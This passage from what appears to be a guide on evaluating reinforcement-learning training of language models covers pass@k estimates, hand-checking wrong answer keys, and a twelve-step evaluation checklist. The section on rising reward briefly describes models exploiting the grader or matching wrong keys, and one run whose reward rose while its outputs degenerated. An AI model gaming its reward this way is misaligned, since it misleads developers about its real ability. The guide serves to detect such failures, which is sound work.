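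The report should give both pass@1 and pass@k, because they can move in opposite directions. After GRPO on MATH, Chen and colleagues' model had a higher pass@1 on MATH-500 (77.5%, up from 64.5%) but a lower pass@256 (93.0%, down from 96.2%). If a model gets c of N attempts right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

With two successes in 16 attempts, the unbiased estimator of pass@8 gives 0.77. Putting the measured pass rate of 2/16 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.66, and this method underestimates pass@8 on average.

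The report should also list the numbers of questions gained and lost, together with the same counts for an untrained copy.

#### Checking the hardest questions by hand

A random sample from the hardest class shows how many of its questions are faulty. To estimate a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the number of questions to check is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

About 26% of the zero-pass questions in the example pool have wrong keys. Estimating that share to within five points requires checking about 296 questions (3.84 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 0.0025), which would cost about $59,000 at $200 each. Because the pool has only 1,157 zero-pass questions, a standard correction for small populations reduces the number to about 236. A developer who doesn't know the error rate should assume 50%, which gives 385 questions before the correction.

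A smaller sample is often enough to make a decision. If 13 of 50 questions have wrong answer keys, the true share is probably between 14% and 38%. That range is too wide to publish as an error rate, but it is enough to rule out training on the class in its current form.

The sample must be random. Checking only questions with a suspicious majority answer would find more errors per question checked, but it would overstate the error rate for the class.

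### Why rising reward is not enough

Rising reward on the training questions may only reflect overfitting. In Chen and colleagues' run, the success rate on the training set rose from 68.7% to 77.1% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder test sets, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The reward can even rise while the model gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. In one run, the accuracy of the majority answers rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, but the share of test answers that ran out of tokens also rose, from 47% to 96%, because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

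Wrong answer keys limit how much reward a model can earn by answering correctly. About 259 of the hardest 1,000 questions in the example pool have wrong keys, so a model that answered every question correctly would earn only 74% of the possible reward. If the reward rises above that, the model must be matching wrong keys or exploiting the grader.

With online filtering, the reward may not rise even when the model improves, because the selected questions get harder too. Only a fixed set of test questions can show the improvement.

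### Checklist

| Step | What to do | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set aside a random test set before filtering. | Losses on the kinds of question that the filter removes |
| 2 | Count wrong, cut-off and unreadable answers separately. | Format or length problems that look like difficulty |
| 3 | Sort the test questions with one set of attempts and take the starting score from another. | Regression to the mean |
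| 4 | Check a random sample of the hardest questions by hand, about 300 for a precise estimate. | Wrong keys and ambiguous questions |
| 5 | Compare topics, formats and solution lengths before and after filtering. | Distribution shift |
| 6 | Read rewarded attempts on questions with low pass rates, before and during training. | Shortcuts and lucky guesses |
| 7 | Train on the filtered set, a random set of equal size, a middle band and the whole pool, with equal steps. | Gains that any selection would have given |
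| 8 | Add the filter's rollouts to its training cost. | Savings that the measurement cancels out |
| 9 | Repeat the runs with at least three seeds, or more for small differences. | A lucky run |
| 10 | During training, track answer length, cut-off answers and scores on random questions from the pool. | Collapse, overfitting and early forgetting |
| 11 | Test all the models under the same conditions, and report pass@1 and pass@k for each difficulty class. | Losses hidden by an average, and extra attempts that look like skill |
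| 12 | Count gained and lost questions, apply the exact test, and compare with an untrained copy. | Noise that looks like learning or forgetting |
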